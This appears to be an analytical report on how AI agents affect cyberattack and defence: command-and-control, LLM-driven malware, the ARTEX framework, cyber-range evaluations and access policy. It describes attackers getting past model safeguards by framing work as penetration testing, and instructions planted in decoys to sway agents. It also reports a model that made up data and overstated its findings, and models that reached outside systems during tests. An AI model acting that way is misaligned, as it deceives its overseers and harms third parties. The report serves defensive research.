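Li and Zhu argue that defenders should expect some attacks to succeed, because organisations have too many connected systems to protect them all, attackers can exploit people's trust, and automated attackers adapt quickly. Since time and money are limited, defenders should spend some of both on resilience, which means keeping essential services running during an attack and recovering quickly afterwards.

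Li and Zhu describe what a resilient system does before, during and after an attack. Beforehand, it anticipates trouble by keeping spare capacity, setting up decoys and simulating attacks on itself. During an attack, it responds by isolating the damaged parts and moving work elsewhere. Afterwards, it learns by reconstructing what happened and changing its defences to prepare for the next attack. Li and Zhu model this with game theory because each side's choices change what the other does next. In this model, the defender wins by limiting the damage over many attacks. For example, if an attacker wants to close a hospital for a week but only takes down its booking system for an hour, the hospital has defended itself well.

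Li and Zhu offer no measurements of their own and cite only PenHeal's results, which concern finding weaknesses and recommending repairs before an attack. Other studies support parts of their argument. The evidence is best for anticipation, because ARTEMIS and AISI's search of its own platform both found real weaknesses before an intruder used them. The evidence on response is mixed. Agents seem to save analysts time, but those in Barnes's simulation often chose the wrong thing to contain. There is hardly any evidence for learning. Li and Zhu envisage agents that learn from incidents by themselves, but Tsegai and colleagues' system improved because researchers studied its predecessors' mistakes, and Banstola and colleagues' agent improved because people rewrote its instructions.

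Extortion is also a problem for the argument. The criminal in Anthropic's 2025 case left the victims' files unencrypted, so a hospital could have kept every service running and still had its patients' records published. Recovery cannot make stolen data secret again. Keeping the intruder out, catching them before they copy much, or storing less data would help more against this kind of attack.

A direct test of resilience would run the same attacks against two copies of a network with equally skilled staff, only one of which had AI agents. The testers would measure hours of lost service, wrongly disconnected machines and the amount of data leaked, then repeat the attacks with small changes. If the network with agents did better in the first round but improved no more than the other in the second, the agents would have helped with responding to attacks but not with learning from them.

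## Command-and-control and counter-C2

An intruder who has a program running on a hospital's computer usually needs a way to direct it. Command-and-control (C2) carries instructions to the compromised machine and results back, and lets one person work on hundreds of machines at once. Some attacks don't need it. A program that wipes every disk it reaches needs no further instructions, and an intruder with a stolen password may be able to use the hospital's own remote-login service. But an intruder who wants to look around, change plans or pick out particular files has to keep a connection open.

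The command-and-control channel has long been a good place to stop an attack because it has to keep working. An exploit may run for less than a second, but a compromised machine that contacts its controller every hour for ten days gives the defender 240 chances to notice. If each contact had an independent 1% chance of revealing the intruder, the defender would detect about 91% of such intrusions. The 1% is invented for illustration, and the chances aren't independent, because a disguise that works once will probably work again. Many machines may also depend on the same server, so an intruder who loses it can lose control of all of them.

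Counter-C2 starts with distinguishing the intruder's traffic from everything else that leaves the network. The defender can then block it, for example by refusing connections to the intruder's server. Seizing the server usually requires a court, the police or a hosting company, but it also helps other victims. The defender can also leave the channel open and mislead the intruder with false files or a decoy machine. According to Li and Zhu, disconnecting a machine at once limits the damage but may alert the intruder, while watching the intruder in a controlled environment may reveal their goals.

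### Coordinating machines and hiding the channel

Li and Zhu give C2 and counter-C2 as one of three examples of attack and defence drawing on the same capabilities. Whether they are right depends on which part of C2 they mean, because an intruder has to both coordinate the compromised machines and hide the channel.

Coordination means deciding which machine does what, tracking the results and changing the plan when something fails. A defender who finds an intruder on forty machines must likewise decide which to disconnect first, track which passwords they have reset, and find another solution for any machine that can't go offline. Li and Zhu imagine a team of defensive agents doing this, with some handling individual machines and others allocating resources between them. If an attacker compromised some of the agents, the rest would isolate the affected area and share out the work.

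Coordination is a shared skill, because an agent that lost track of forty machines would do badly in either attack or defence. The two tasks differ slightly, since the defender has to keep the hospital running, whereas the attacker can abandon any machine that causes trouble. Li and Zhu's claim holds for coordination, but it would do so at almost any stage. Coordination therefore belongs above the table with planning and coding, and evidence of it shouldn't count towards the C2 row.

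An intruder hiding a channel can settle on one disguise, while a defender trying to detect it has to consider many. This makes hiding and detecting a channel opposed tasks, like operational security and threat detection, so Li and Zhu's claim of a shared capability doesn't hold for concealment. They also conclude from that claim that agentic AI favours neither side, but shortly afterwards argue that attackers have a persistent advantage.

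| Part of C2 | Attacker's job | Defender's job | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Assign work to many machines and revise the plan | Assign work to many responders and revise the plan | Shared skill, but not specific to C2 |
| Concealment | Make a channel look ordinary | Find the channel among ordinary traffic | Opposed tasks |
| Deception | Recognise a decoy | Build a decoy that an intruder will believe | Opposed tasks |

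### Malware that consults AI models

For C2, attackers first used AI as a programming assistant. In November 2025, Google reported that state-sponsored groups from North Korea, Iran and China were using its Gemini models throughout their operations, including to develop C2. In their study of banned Claude accounts, Guru and colleagues found that more of the specialised users were building C2 infrastructure and remote-access programs in the second half of the study than in the first, but they give no separate figure for C2.

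Google's 2025 findings also included malware that queries a language model while running. Some of it received commands from AI models instead of a traditional C2 server. Google called some of these techniques experimental and treated them as an early sign of what might come. Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and systemic failures, and did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

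The clearest example of AI in C2 is CLOSEDQUORUM, Windows malware that Cisco's threat research group, Talos, found and named (Fetterman, 2026, *The Closed Quorum*). Its developer designed it to steal passwords and cryptocurrency by letting commercial AI models choose each action, with no person sending commands and no control server run by the attacker. Talos worked this out from the code. The public copy had dummy credentials, so Talos never saw the whole process run, and it hasn't confirmed any use against real victims. Talos linked the developer to posts on criminal forums, so the program is probably a criminal's prototype rather than a researcher's demonstration.

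Fetterman argues that such malware saves the attacker's attention, because it can carry on while they sleep. This may not matter much for a single attack, since C2 made up an average of only 6.4% of the cost in Google DeepMind's analysis. It would matter more to somebody running hundreds of intrusions at once, who can't watch them all.

CLOSEDQUORUM might also be hard to detect, since its requests would go to AI services that many legitimate programs use. Because this advantage comes from the services' popularity, it is not evidence that the models are good at disguising traffic.

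Another program, ToxNetV2, controls a botnet (a network of compromised machines). Joe Security, which makes malware analysis tools, calls it an AI-assisted botnet controller in *ToxNetV2* (August 2026). Antipov (2026) reports in *Новый Linux-ботнет ToxNetV2 доверил управление сервером языковой модели* ("New Linux botnet ToxNetV2 entrusts its server to a language model") that a language model can influence what the control server does. This shows that somebody has built such a controller, but an analyst would have to compare the botnet's performance with and without the model to show that it helps.

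### ARTEX and Google's October 2026 report

There is much better evidence that attackers use AI to coordinate real intrusions. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (30 October 2026) describes intruders using ARTEX and similar frameworks for highly automated intrusions. ARTEX is an open-source penetration-testing tool in which a group of AI agents pursues a goal set by a person. The change was quick, since in September Google had described the more advanced attackers as only beginning to move from simple prompts to agents.

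The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that malicious use began by August, about a month after the tool's release. Some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In a campaign against South Korean financial institutions, intruders stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. This evidence comes from attacks on real victims, unlike the analysis of CLOSEDQUORUM's code.

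*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises the security company CrowdStrike's account of a China-linked group that directed parallel attacks against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. A human operator managed a hierarchy of agents, which shared what they knew and tried another route when blocked. The figure of 200 counts the organisations targeted and doesn't show how many the group got into.

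None of this shows that AI improved the hidden channel. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the framework and says it sped up their existing reconnaissance, credential attacks and exploitation of web applications. C2 isn't on that list. According to the FBI, intruders using ARTEX installed existing open-source programs for remote access, and Dekel and Fakterman also found that attackers' agents relied on standard tools. A map should therefore record ARTEX as strong evidence that agents can coordinate attacks, but almost no evidence that they can keep a channel hidden.

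### Takedowns

ARTEX's developer, who said the tool was for authorised testing, withdrew its code from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, with little visible effect. The FBI cites a count of over 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed on the internet in early November. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports a later count of 8,427, of which 90% first appeared after the withdrawal. The campaign against more than 200 organisations began on 17 October, nine days after the developer withdrew the code.

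The console counts are a rough measure of malicious use. Researchers identified the consoles by internet address, so one that changed address might count twice, and consoles behind a firewall don't appear. Some may also belong to legitimate testers or curious people. But the counts are good evidence that withdrawing a popular open-source tool doesn't remove it, because anybody with a copy can keep using and sharing it.

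Seizing a control server has a more immediate effect, because the machines that depend on it stop receiving the intruder's orders. In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers behind Emotet, one of the largest botnets of its time. Emotet was spreading again by November. The ten-month disruption was useful but temporary, and an attacker whose agents can rebuild a control network quickly might return sooner.

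### Detecting the traffic

As with phishing, the main difficulty is the amount of honest traffic around the hidden channel. Suppose a company has 5,000 machines, each making 2,000 outside connections a day, and one of them contacts an intruder's server every hour. A detector that catches 90% of the malicious connections and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the others would raise about 22 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day. (All these numbers are invented.)

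The 22 true alarms all come from one machine, while the false ones might be spread across the company at about one for every five machines. An agent that considered each machine's behaviour over a day could therefore do much better than one that judged each connection separately. False alarms also cluster, however. A program that checks for updates every hour will look suspicious each time, and somebody has to know that it is harmless.

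An accuracy figure for a detector means little without the number of false alarms per machine per day. In a simulation for the C2 stage, Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model explain Windows event logs. It took less than three minutes, and they rated its accuracy "high". But all the logs came from attack samples, so the test couldn't show how often the model would raise an alarm about an uncompromised machine.

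AI agents may be easier to notice than human intruders for now. The FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy, like that of the automated attack Google reported in November. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that detection leads triggered by AI agents grew at 2.5 times the rate of those triggered by people. This doesn't show how many of the leads came from agents, or how many of those agents were malicious, since a company's own agents may do things that look like an attack.

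Detecting an agent isn't enough if it finishes before the defender can respond. If an agent contacts its command server once an hour, a three-hour intrusion gives the defender three chances to detect it, compared with 240 for a ten-day intrusion. A noisy agent will give the defender many more chances, but the FBI warns that the speed of these attacks leaves little time for a coordinated response. Against this kind of intruder, faster containment may help more than a more sensitive detector, provided it doesn't disconnect the wrong machines.

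### Decoys for AI agents

Decoys avoid many false alarms. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to a fake patient database, so almost any attempt deserves attention. Agents that try everything they can reach should be particularly likely to try a decoy.

A decoy could also help identify an intruder as an AI agent. An agent may respond to new information faster than any person could, and it may act on a sentence in a file that a human would ignore. In Barnes's experiment, planted instructions sometimes influenced the defending agents. An attacker's agent also has to read text that its opponent controls, so it may have the same weakness, which gives some reason to think that instructions planted in a decoy could reveal it.

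A decoy that influenced a quarter of agents would miss most of them, and a fast response might come from an ordinary script rather than an AI agent. A hospital's own agents might also read the planted text. A useful test would measure how many attacking agents the decoy identified, how many scripts, people and legitimate agents it mistook for them, and whether it delayed the attackers.

When models are cheap, a decoy hurts an attacker more by wasting time than by wasting money. In one of the intrusions CrowdStrike describes, the agents used roughly 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone. A decoy that made them use another 100 million might cost the attacker very little, but it could give the defender time to disconnect the real database.

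### When the provider can cut off the attack

An attack that depends on a model hosted by a provider has a weakness that older C2 didn't have. The provider can refuse the requests, limit their number or close the account without finding the attacker's server or waiting for police in another country to seize it. *When command and control moves into model APIs* (Neely, 2026) adds that the requests may leave traces on the provider's systems, but this doesn't establish what providers can see or whether any has detected CLOSEDQUORUM.

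SecurityBrief reports that Google disrupted several campaigns by disabling accounts and other assets. Anthropic also bans accounts and blocks some requests as they arrive. The number of closed accounts doesn't measure how many attacks the closures stopped, because an attacker may open another account or move to another provider.

Some attackers already avoid depending on a single AI provider. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) notes that CLOSEDQUORUM can continue if one of its AI services drops out. If malware could run on any one of four services, and each provider had an independent 70% chance of cutting it off, the chance that all four would do so would be only 24%. Providers could raise that chance by warning each other.

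An attacker can also use somebody else's account. In an intrusion that SecurityBrief describes, the attacker got into a company's cloud environment, switched on its AI services and tried to obtain more computing power for their own AI work. The provider would see requests from a paying customer. It might still notice the volume of requests to its AI models, which reached nearly 200,000 in two minutes in one campaign that CrowdStrike reports. However, closing the account could also disrupt the victim's legitimate work.

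Cutting off access also requires the provider to recognise an attack, which is hard when a penetration tester would send the same requests. ARTEX has no model of its own and works with many providers' models, including Claude and GPT. Low-cost models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were the most common on the attackers' consoles that researchers examined. The FBI attributes this partly to the models showing no visible safeguards when a user presents the work as penetration testing. Strict rules at one provider will mostly move such users to another provider.

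No provider can cut off a model that runs on the attacker's own machines. The attacker needs only a copy of an openly available model. These models are some months behind the best hosted ones but may be good enough. The automated attack that Otto describes used both open and hosted models, so closing the attacker's accounts might have weakened the attack without stopping it.

Running a model privately can be slow. If the attacker's hardware could read 5,000 tokens a second (another invented figure), it would need more than three days to read 1.4 billion tokens, though reusing earlier results could shorten that considerably. Cutting attackers off from hosted models may therefore slow them down even when it can't stop them, and police or a hosting company can still seize their hardware.

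### How to strengthen this row

The evidence on AI and hidden C2 channels is thinner than the evidence on AI and software flaws. Outside firms have checked thousands of flaws found by AI, and a public ledger records the repairs. The evidence on C2 consists of a few malware analyses and a growing number of reports on coordinated intrusions, mostly from companies that sell security services. None of those reports measures whether a model made a channel harder to detect.

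A better study would use the same models for attack and defence in a cyber range with realistic legitimate traffic. One agent would try to keep control of several machines for a week while another tried to find and cut its command-and-control channel. The testers would record the hours until detection, the false alarms per machine and any legitimate services the defender interrupted. They would repeat the test with a fixed, ordinary channel and with a human defender, to separate the attacking model's effect from the defending model's.

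Testers with enough models could check whether the models best at hiding channels were also best at finding them. If this held even among models of similar general ability, "opposed tasks" would be the wrong label for concealment. Coordination would need a separate test, in which everyone could see the channel and models were scored only on how well they managed the machines.

Model providers could supply the missing field evidence on cutting off attackers' access to their models. For each attack they interrupt, they could publish how long it had been running, whether the same attacker came back, and whether the victim saw the intrusion stop, none of which can be inferred from a count of closed accounts.

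## Attacks and defences run by agents from start to finish

An agent can do well in every row of the table and still be unable to carry out an intrusion, because it also has to use what it learns at one stage in the next, notice when something hasn't worked, and choose between several ways forward. Anthropic and other companies call this orchestration. Like planning and coding, it affects every row and so should be listed above the table, but it needs separate evidence.

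Small chances of failure add up over a long attack. If an intrusion takes *n* steps and the agent has an independent chance *p* of completing each one, it completes them all with probability *p*^*n*. An agent that completes 90% of steps would look strong at any single stage, but it would finish about 3% of 32-step attacks. If it notices each failure and gets one more try at the same odds, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the agent finishes about 72% of those attacks, even though its chance of success on each try is unchanged.

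The calculation simplifies real intrusions. An agent that has misunderstood a network will probably fail the same way twice, and a failed attempt may set off an alarm that ends the attack. But the calculation helps explain why a modest improvement in recovering from mistakes can matter more than a large improvement at a single stage.

### The espionage campaign of November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) makes the best-known case for treating orchestration as a separate capability. The attackers used Claude Code to carry out the intrusions, whereas most criminals had used models for advice. Fortune (2025) reports Anthropic's estimate that AI did roughly 80–90% of the work, and that at the peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second.

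Guru and colleagues later compared this group with the other accounts Anthropic had banned. The group used 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK, much like dozens of medium-risk accounts. Yet it got into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to orchestration, because the agent decided during the attack what to do next and what to collect. ATT&CK had no entry for orchestration or for an agent changing course mid-attack.

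Across all the accounts, the number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, and so explains about 7% of the variation. Counting the techniques an attacker covers on a map is therefore a poor way to judge how dangerous they are. But the score can't establish that orchestration made this group dangerous, because one of its three parts is the model's contribution to the harm. A group that hands most of its work to a model will score highly on that part however well the attack goes.

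Outsiders had doubts about the disclosure. CyberScoop quotes a security researcher, Beaumont, who complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the traces by which other organisations can recognise the same attacker. He added that the techniques it described were all off-the-shelf and detectable with existing tools. Anthropic's Jacob Klein answered that the company had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with whom it has information-sharing agreements, but didn't want to publish them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, shared some of the concern about transparency but gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks at all. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without the indicators, defenders can't tell whether they were victims too.

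Beaumont's point about ordinary techniques supports Anthropic's argument more than it weakens it. If none of the individual techniques was new, anything new about the campaign must have been in how the agent combined them. The missing evidence is a more serious problem because nobody outside Anthropic can check the 80–90% figure. That figure also depends on what counts as work. If work is measured by volume, a program that sends several requests a second will do most of it, even if a person makes the few important decisions.

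Anthropic also reported that Claude overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data. If an agent wrongly concludes that a password works, it will base its next steps on that mistake. Such errors were one reason Anthropic thought at the time that a fully autonomous attack was still unlikely.

### The Last Ones

UK AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes systems that control industrial equipment.

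| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

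The April version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, completing all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

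AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the figures for the later version and GPT-5.5. With ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be luck. The later version's three successes on Cooling Tower are firmer evidence that it improved, because the April version got stuck in that range's ordinary IT systems and never finished. Both versions had the same name, so a map that records only "Mythos Preview" would be ambiguous.

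AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. Other conditions made the attack easier. The model started with access to the network, the designers had planted weaknesses for it to find, no active defenders were present, and the model wasn't penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but that the test couldn't show how it would perform against a well-defended one.

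### Zero Energy

AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy to try to answer that question. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its purpose is to test whether models can find and exploit a route that nobody planted. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the design.

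AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all twelve of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that it completed; an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's record suggests a true success rate of at least about 78% under these conditions. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months it took to build the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it.

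AISI gave the models a goal but no method. It says they treated the range as a research problem, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, combining what they had learned from different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The behaviour is good evidence that the models can choose their next step when no known technique works. No map based on the kill chain has a separate row for this ability.

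The conditions limit what else the result can support:

| Condition | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | It measures what the models can do, not what the public can get them to do |
| Protection software ran automatically, but no person or agent responded to it | It doesn't show whether a security team would have stopped the models |
| A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start | It shows little about getting in from outside |
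| A Windows protection was off, and the updates dated from before September 2026 | The network was weaker than a fully patched one |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | There were fewer ways in, but also less to search |
| The goal was administrative control of the research systems | It doesn't show whether the models could steal data unnoticed or do damage |

The setup error matters most for mapping the results to the kill chain. The models had no login details, but the error let them skip breaking into the outward-facing machines, so AISI describes the starting point as assumed compromise. Because of this error and the narrow goal, Zero Energy tested only the middle of the kill chain. AISI plans two separate tests for the next version, one starting outside the network and one with a foothold inside.

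*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the old updates among the report's caveats, but they matter less than they seem to, since the Moody's analysis suggests that real organisations are often months behind as well. It probably matters more that nobody was watching the range. The median run took 15 hours, which would give a staffed security team time to notice, and when AISI searched its own research platform, its more advanced monitoring did pick up agents that behaved aggressively.

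Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets, which seems to contradict AISI's result for the same model. The two organisations probably define "hardened" differently. Irregular tests models on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. AISI tested a network that was designed using good defensive practice but still had many possible attack routes, some of them opened by mistake. The definition also matters for OpenAI's "Critical" rating, because a model can qualify by devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target.

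### Better steps or better orchestration?

Irregular has a benchmark for long operations called CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan an attack, adapt it and recover when something goes wrong partway through. GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 27%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 59%, solving nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Irregular also gave both models short, self-contained tasks, where the differences were smaller:

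| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Network attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

These figures could reflect a much larger improvement in orchestration than in the skills it combines, or simply better performance on individual steps. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had found the older model weak at orchestration, and worse when a task required it to stay coherent over a long period or make quick decisions. But in a scenario of eight independent steps, a model that completes 85% of steps finishes 27% of its attempts. Raising the rate per step to 94% would raise the total to 61%, with no improvement in planning or recovery.

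A tester could separate the two explanations by giving a model each step of a scenario separately, with the correct starting position, and multiplying the success rates. A model that finishes the whole scenario more often than the product predicts is recovering from its mistakes, and one that finishes less often is losing track. This test would be laborious because in a real network the starting position for each step depends on how the agent carried out the previous one.

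Lin and colleagues' test on a university network is better evidence that orchestration is a separate ability. The ARTEMIS agent scored nearly three times as high there as a simpler agent with the same model, though the two did about equally well on isolated challenges. ARTEMIS's scaffolding therefore probably caused its higher score on the network.

The evasion figures matter just as much to defenders. Astra improved or scored near the maximum on every measure except evasion, where it still succeeded only about half the time. That weakness has no effect on a network that nobody monitors, such as Zero Energy.

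### Agent-run intrusions in 2026

By late 2026, the evidence for orchestration extended beyond Anthropic's account of one campaign. Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the FBI had all described intruders using the ARTEX framework. In November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors describing incidents that involved such frameworks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that ARTEX was reportedly behind an incident at the European Commission.

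The NCSC gives no count, and reports of a noisy tool will increase once people have learned to look for it, even if its use isn't growing. Still, the timing suggests that its use may be growing. As late as 22 September, news coverage of the agency's warnings noted that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

According to the NCSC, the intruders exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. It says the agents made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, helped by openly available models and illegal resale of access to commercial ones. A map that recorded only new abilities at each stage could therefore show almost nothing, while the number of organisations under attack went up. This is the clearest practical reason to give orchestration its own entry.

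Agents have also broken into real systems without a criminal directing them. In July 2026, an AI model undergoing a security evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says that Astra, which it had not yet released, was not involved. The break-in was one of several cases that summer in which models from leading developers reached outside systems during tests. Because the models mostly used basic methods, these incidents are evidence that agents can act on real networks, but not that they can defeat strong defences.

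### Defence over many steps

A defensive counterpart to these attacks would detect an intruder, work out what they had done, contain them, repair the damage and check the repair, all without human help. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces guidance, written with the NCSC, that covers most of these tasks and groups them into hardening systems beforehand, detecting and investigating threats, and automating mitigation and response. A person can stay in charge of the first two and use the agent's findings, but in automated response the agent itself changes systems that people are using.

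In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can. He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works and can try something else when it doesn't, while defensive work often has no clear point of success.

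Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, summarises the argument that a failed attack usually just fails, whereas a failed defensive action can take down the service it was meant to protect. Somebody therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. Chismon concludes that defenders should begin with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence, and that nobody should yet rely on agents to defend a network.

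The risk that a defending agent will disrupt live systems grows with each action it takes, just as an attacking agent's risk of failure does. If a defending agent takes 32 actions, each with a 1% chance of breaking something important, it has a better than one in four chance of causing at least one outage. An attacking agent with the same 1% failure rate per action would complete 72% of its 32-action attempts and could retry after the others. Even if the two agents were equally good at planning, the defender's mistakes would have much worse consequences.

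Some actions are much safer to automate than others. In its framework, the NCSC judges them by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those standards, an agent might be allowed to quarantine a suspicious email attachment, which staff can release a minute later, but not to shut down the server that checks every login in a hospital.

Chismon's point about feedback is strong, but it doesn't apply equally to all defensive work. An agent that patches software can test its own patch, as the systems in DARPA's contest did during about 143 hours of work without human help. The contest is the best evidence that agents working alone for long periods can help defenders. But the systems repaired programs before anyone had attacked them, and nobody's daily work depended on the copies they changed.

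Attackers don't always get clear feedback either. An intruder may not learn that a security team is watching until the team disconnects them, and a decoy is designed to make an attack look successful. This might partly explain why evasion improved so little between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, though Irregular's results can't show this.

The evidence for defensive agents is weaker once an intruder is inside. The repair plans in *SecRespond* mostly failed because they stopped too early, which looks like the problem orchestration is supposed to solve.

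So far, nobody has shown that planning over many steps helps defenders as much as it helps attackers. The evidence on attack includes two very strong models completing a hardened range and real intruders using agents at scale. The evidence on defence covers patching in a contest, repair plans that nobody carried out, and time savings for analysts who made the final decisions. Defenders might gain as much from the models that solved Zero Energy, but a fair comparison would have to test those models on a defensive task of similar length.

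### Agents on both sides

Putting an attacking and a defending agent in the same network would also solve part of the feedback problem. After the defending agent repairs something, the attacking agent can try the same route again, so the defender finds out immediately whether the repair worked. This feedback is limited because it doesn't show whether other routes remain open or whether the repair has locked out staff.

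Britain plans to build a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical national infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against threats in real time. The NCSC says the system will need reliable and explainable AI, and it is preparing a research agenda on how to make autonomous defensive actions safe. Cyber Shield is therefore evidence of what the government wants, and shouldn't be mapped as an existing capability of defensive agents.

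Existing tests come close to measuring attacking and defending agents against each other. Barnes's simulation put a defending agent against an attacker who kept advancing, but it scored only the defender. Kassianik and colleagues tested the same models on attack and defence, but never against each other. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. If agents handle the response, AISI could measure both sides at once.

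Such a test would be easy to misread. If developers improved the attacking and defending agents equally, the attacker might win half the time every year, and a reader could conclude that neither agent had improved. Testers would therefore need to run each new model against the same older attacker and the same older defender. They would also need to test attackers against simple automatic rules, since a noisy attacker might lose to those as often as to an expensive agent. And they should count every service the defender interrupted, because a defending agent could stop all attacks by disconnecting the whole network.

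## Using the map to decide access and defensive priorities

A hospital can use a finished map to decide which defences to pay for first. An AI developer can use it to set access rules, but strong evidence in the attack column isn't enough on its own to justify a refusal. For each row, the developer also has to estimate how much a refusal would hinder attackers and defenders. The effect on attackers depends on whether the stage is a bottleneck and whether they can get the same help elsewhere. The effect on defenders depends on how the row's attack and defence functions relate.

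### Promote, manage or deny

Differential access means shaping who can use a capable model so that defenders gain more than attackers. Ordinary safeguards only try to prevent misuse, whereas differential access also considers which defenders need the model and whether they are able to use it. A developer has three broad approaches:

| Approach | What the developer does | Best suited to | Main drawback |
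|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Releases the model openly, or helps defenders adopt it | Lower-risk capabilities, especially those that open models already have | Attackers can use it too |
| Manage access | Checks who users are and controls which capabilities they get | Medium-risk capabilities | It is complicated to run and may slow adoption |
| Deny by default | Gives the model to a few selected defenders and monitors them closely | The highest-risk capabilities, such as those that rival a state's hackers | Most defenders get no direct benefit |

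A developer can mix the approaches. For example, it could let anyone use a model to explain security logs but let only verified testers use it to write exploits.

Who should get access depends partly on what the model can do, including what other people could make it do with better scaffolding or further training. It also depends on how mature the defenders are, meaning how well they can use a powerful model securely, and on how many people depend on them. Finally, the developer needs a specific goal. Security researchers and maintainers are the obvious candidates if the goal is to reduce flaws in widely used open-source software, but a goal of keeping hospitals running would point to different people with different needs.

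Defenders usually need more mature security to get access to more capable models. This is sensible, because an organisation that can't protect its own accounts may end up giving an intruder access to the model. But it excludes organisations that are important and badly defended, such as a small rural hospital. One way to help is to offer attacks as a service, where the model's operator keeps control of the model, attacks the hospital's network with its permission and reports the weaknesses. The hospital would still need somebody to fix them.

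### Who gets access now

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is a form of managed access. Guru and colleagues distinguish the dual-use work it covers from activities the company blocks outright, such as ransomware development. This division fits the map fairly well, since defenders often need to look for flaws but rarely need new ransomware.

OpenAI's trusted access for vetted defenders works in a similar way. GPT-5.6 Sol refused most of Kassianik and colleagues' attack challenges until OpenAI verified their account, so verification can evidently make a model far more useful to an honest tester. It would presumably do the same for an attacker who passed the checks.

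Project Glasswing was closer to deny by default. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* describes it as a tightly controlled programme for selected technology companies, security firms and infrastructure maintainers, created instead of a public release. Even after Anthropic expanded it to about 200 partners, it excluded nearly every organisation. Those organisations can still benefit when a partner fixes software they use, but they can't use the model on their own networks.

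There is much less evidence on whether these schemes keep attackers out. Guru and colleagues' account of the verification programme gives no admission criteria and no figures for applicants rejected or admitted users later found to be malicious. Glasswing's partners have found many flaws, which shows that the access was useful to them but not that the restriction prevented any attacks. The backlog of unrepaired flaws in open-source software is another reason not to judge a scheme by what its members find.

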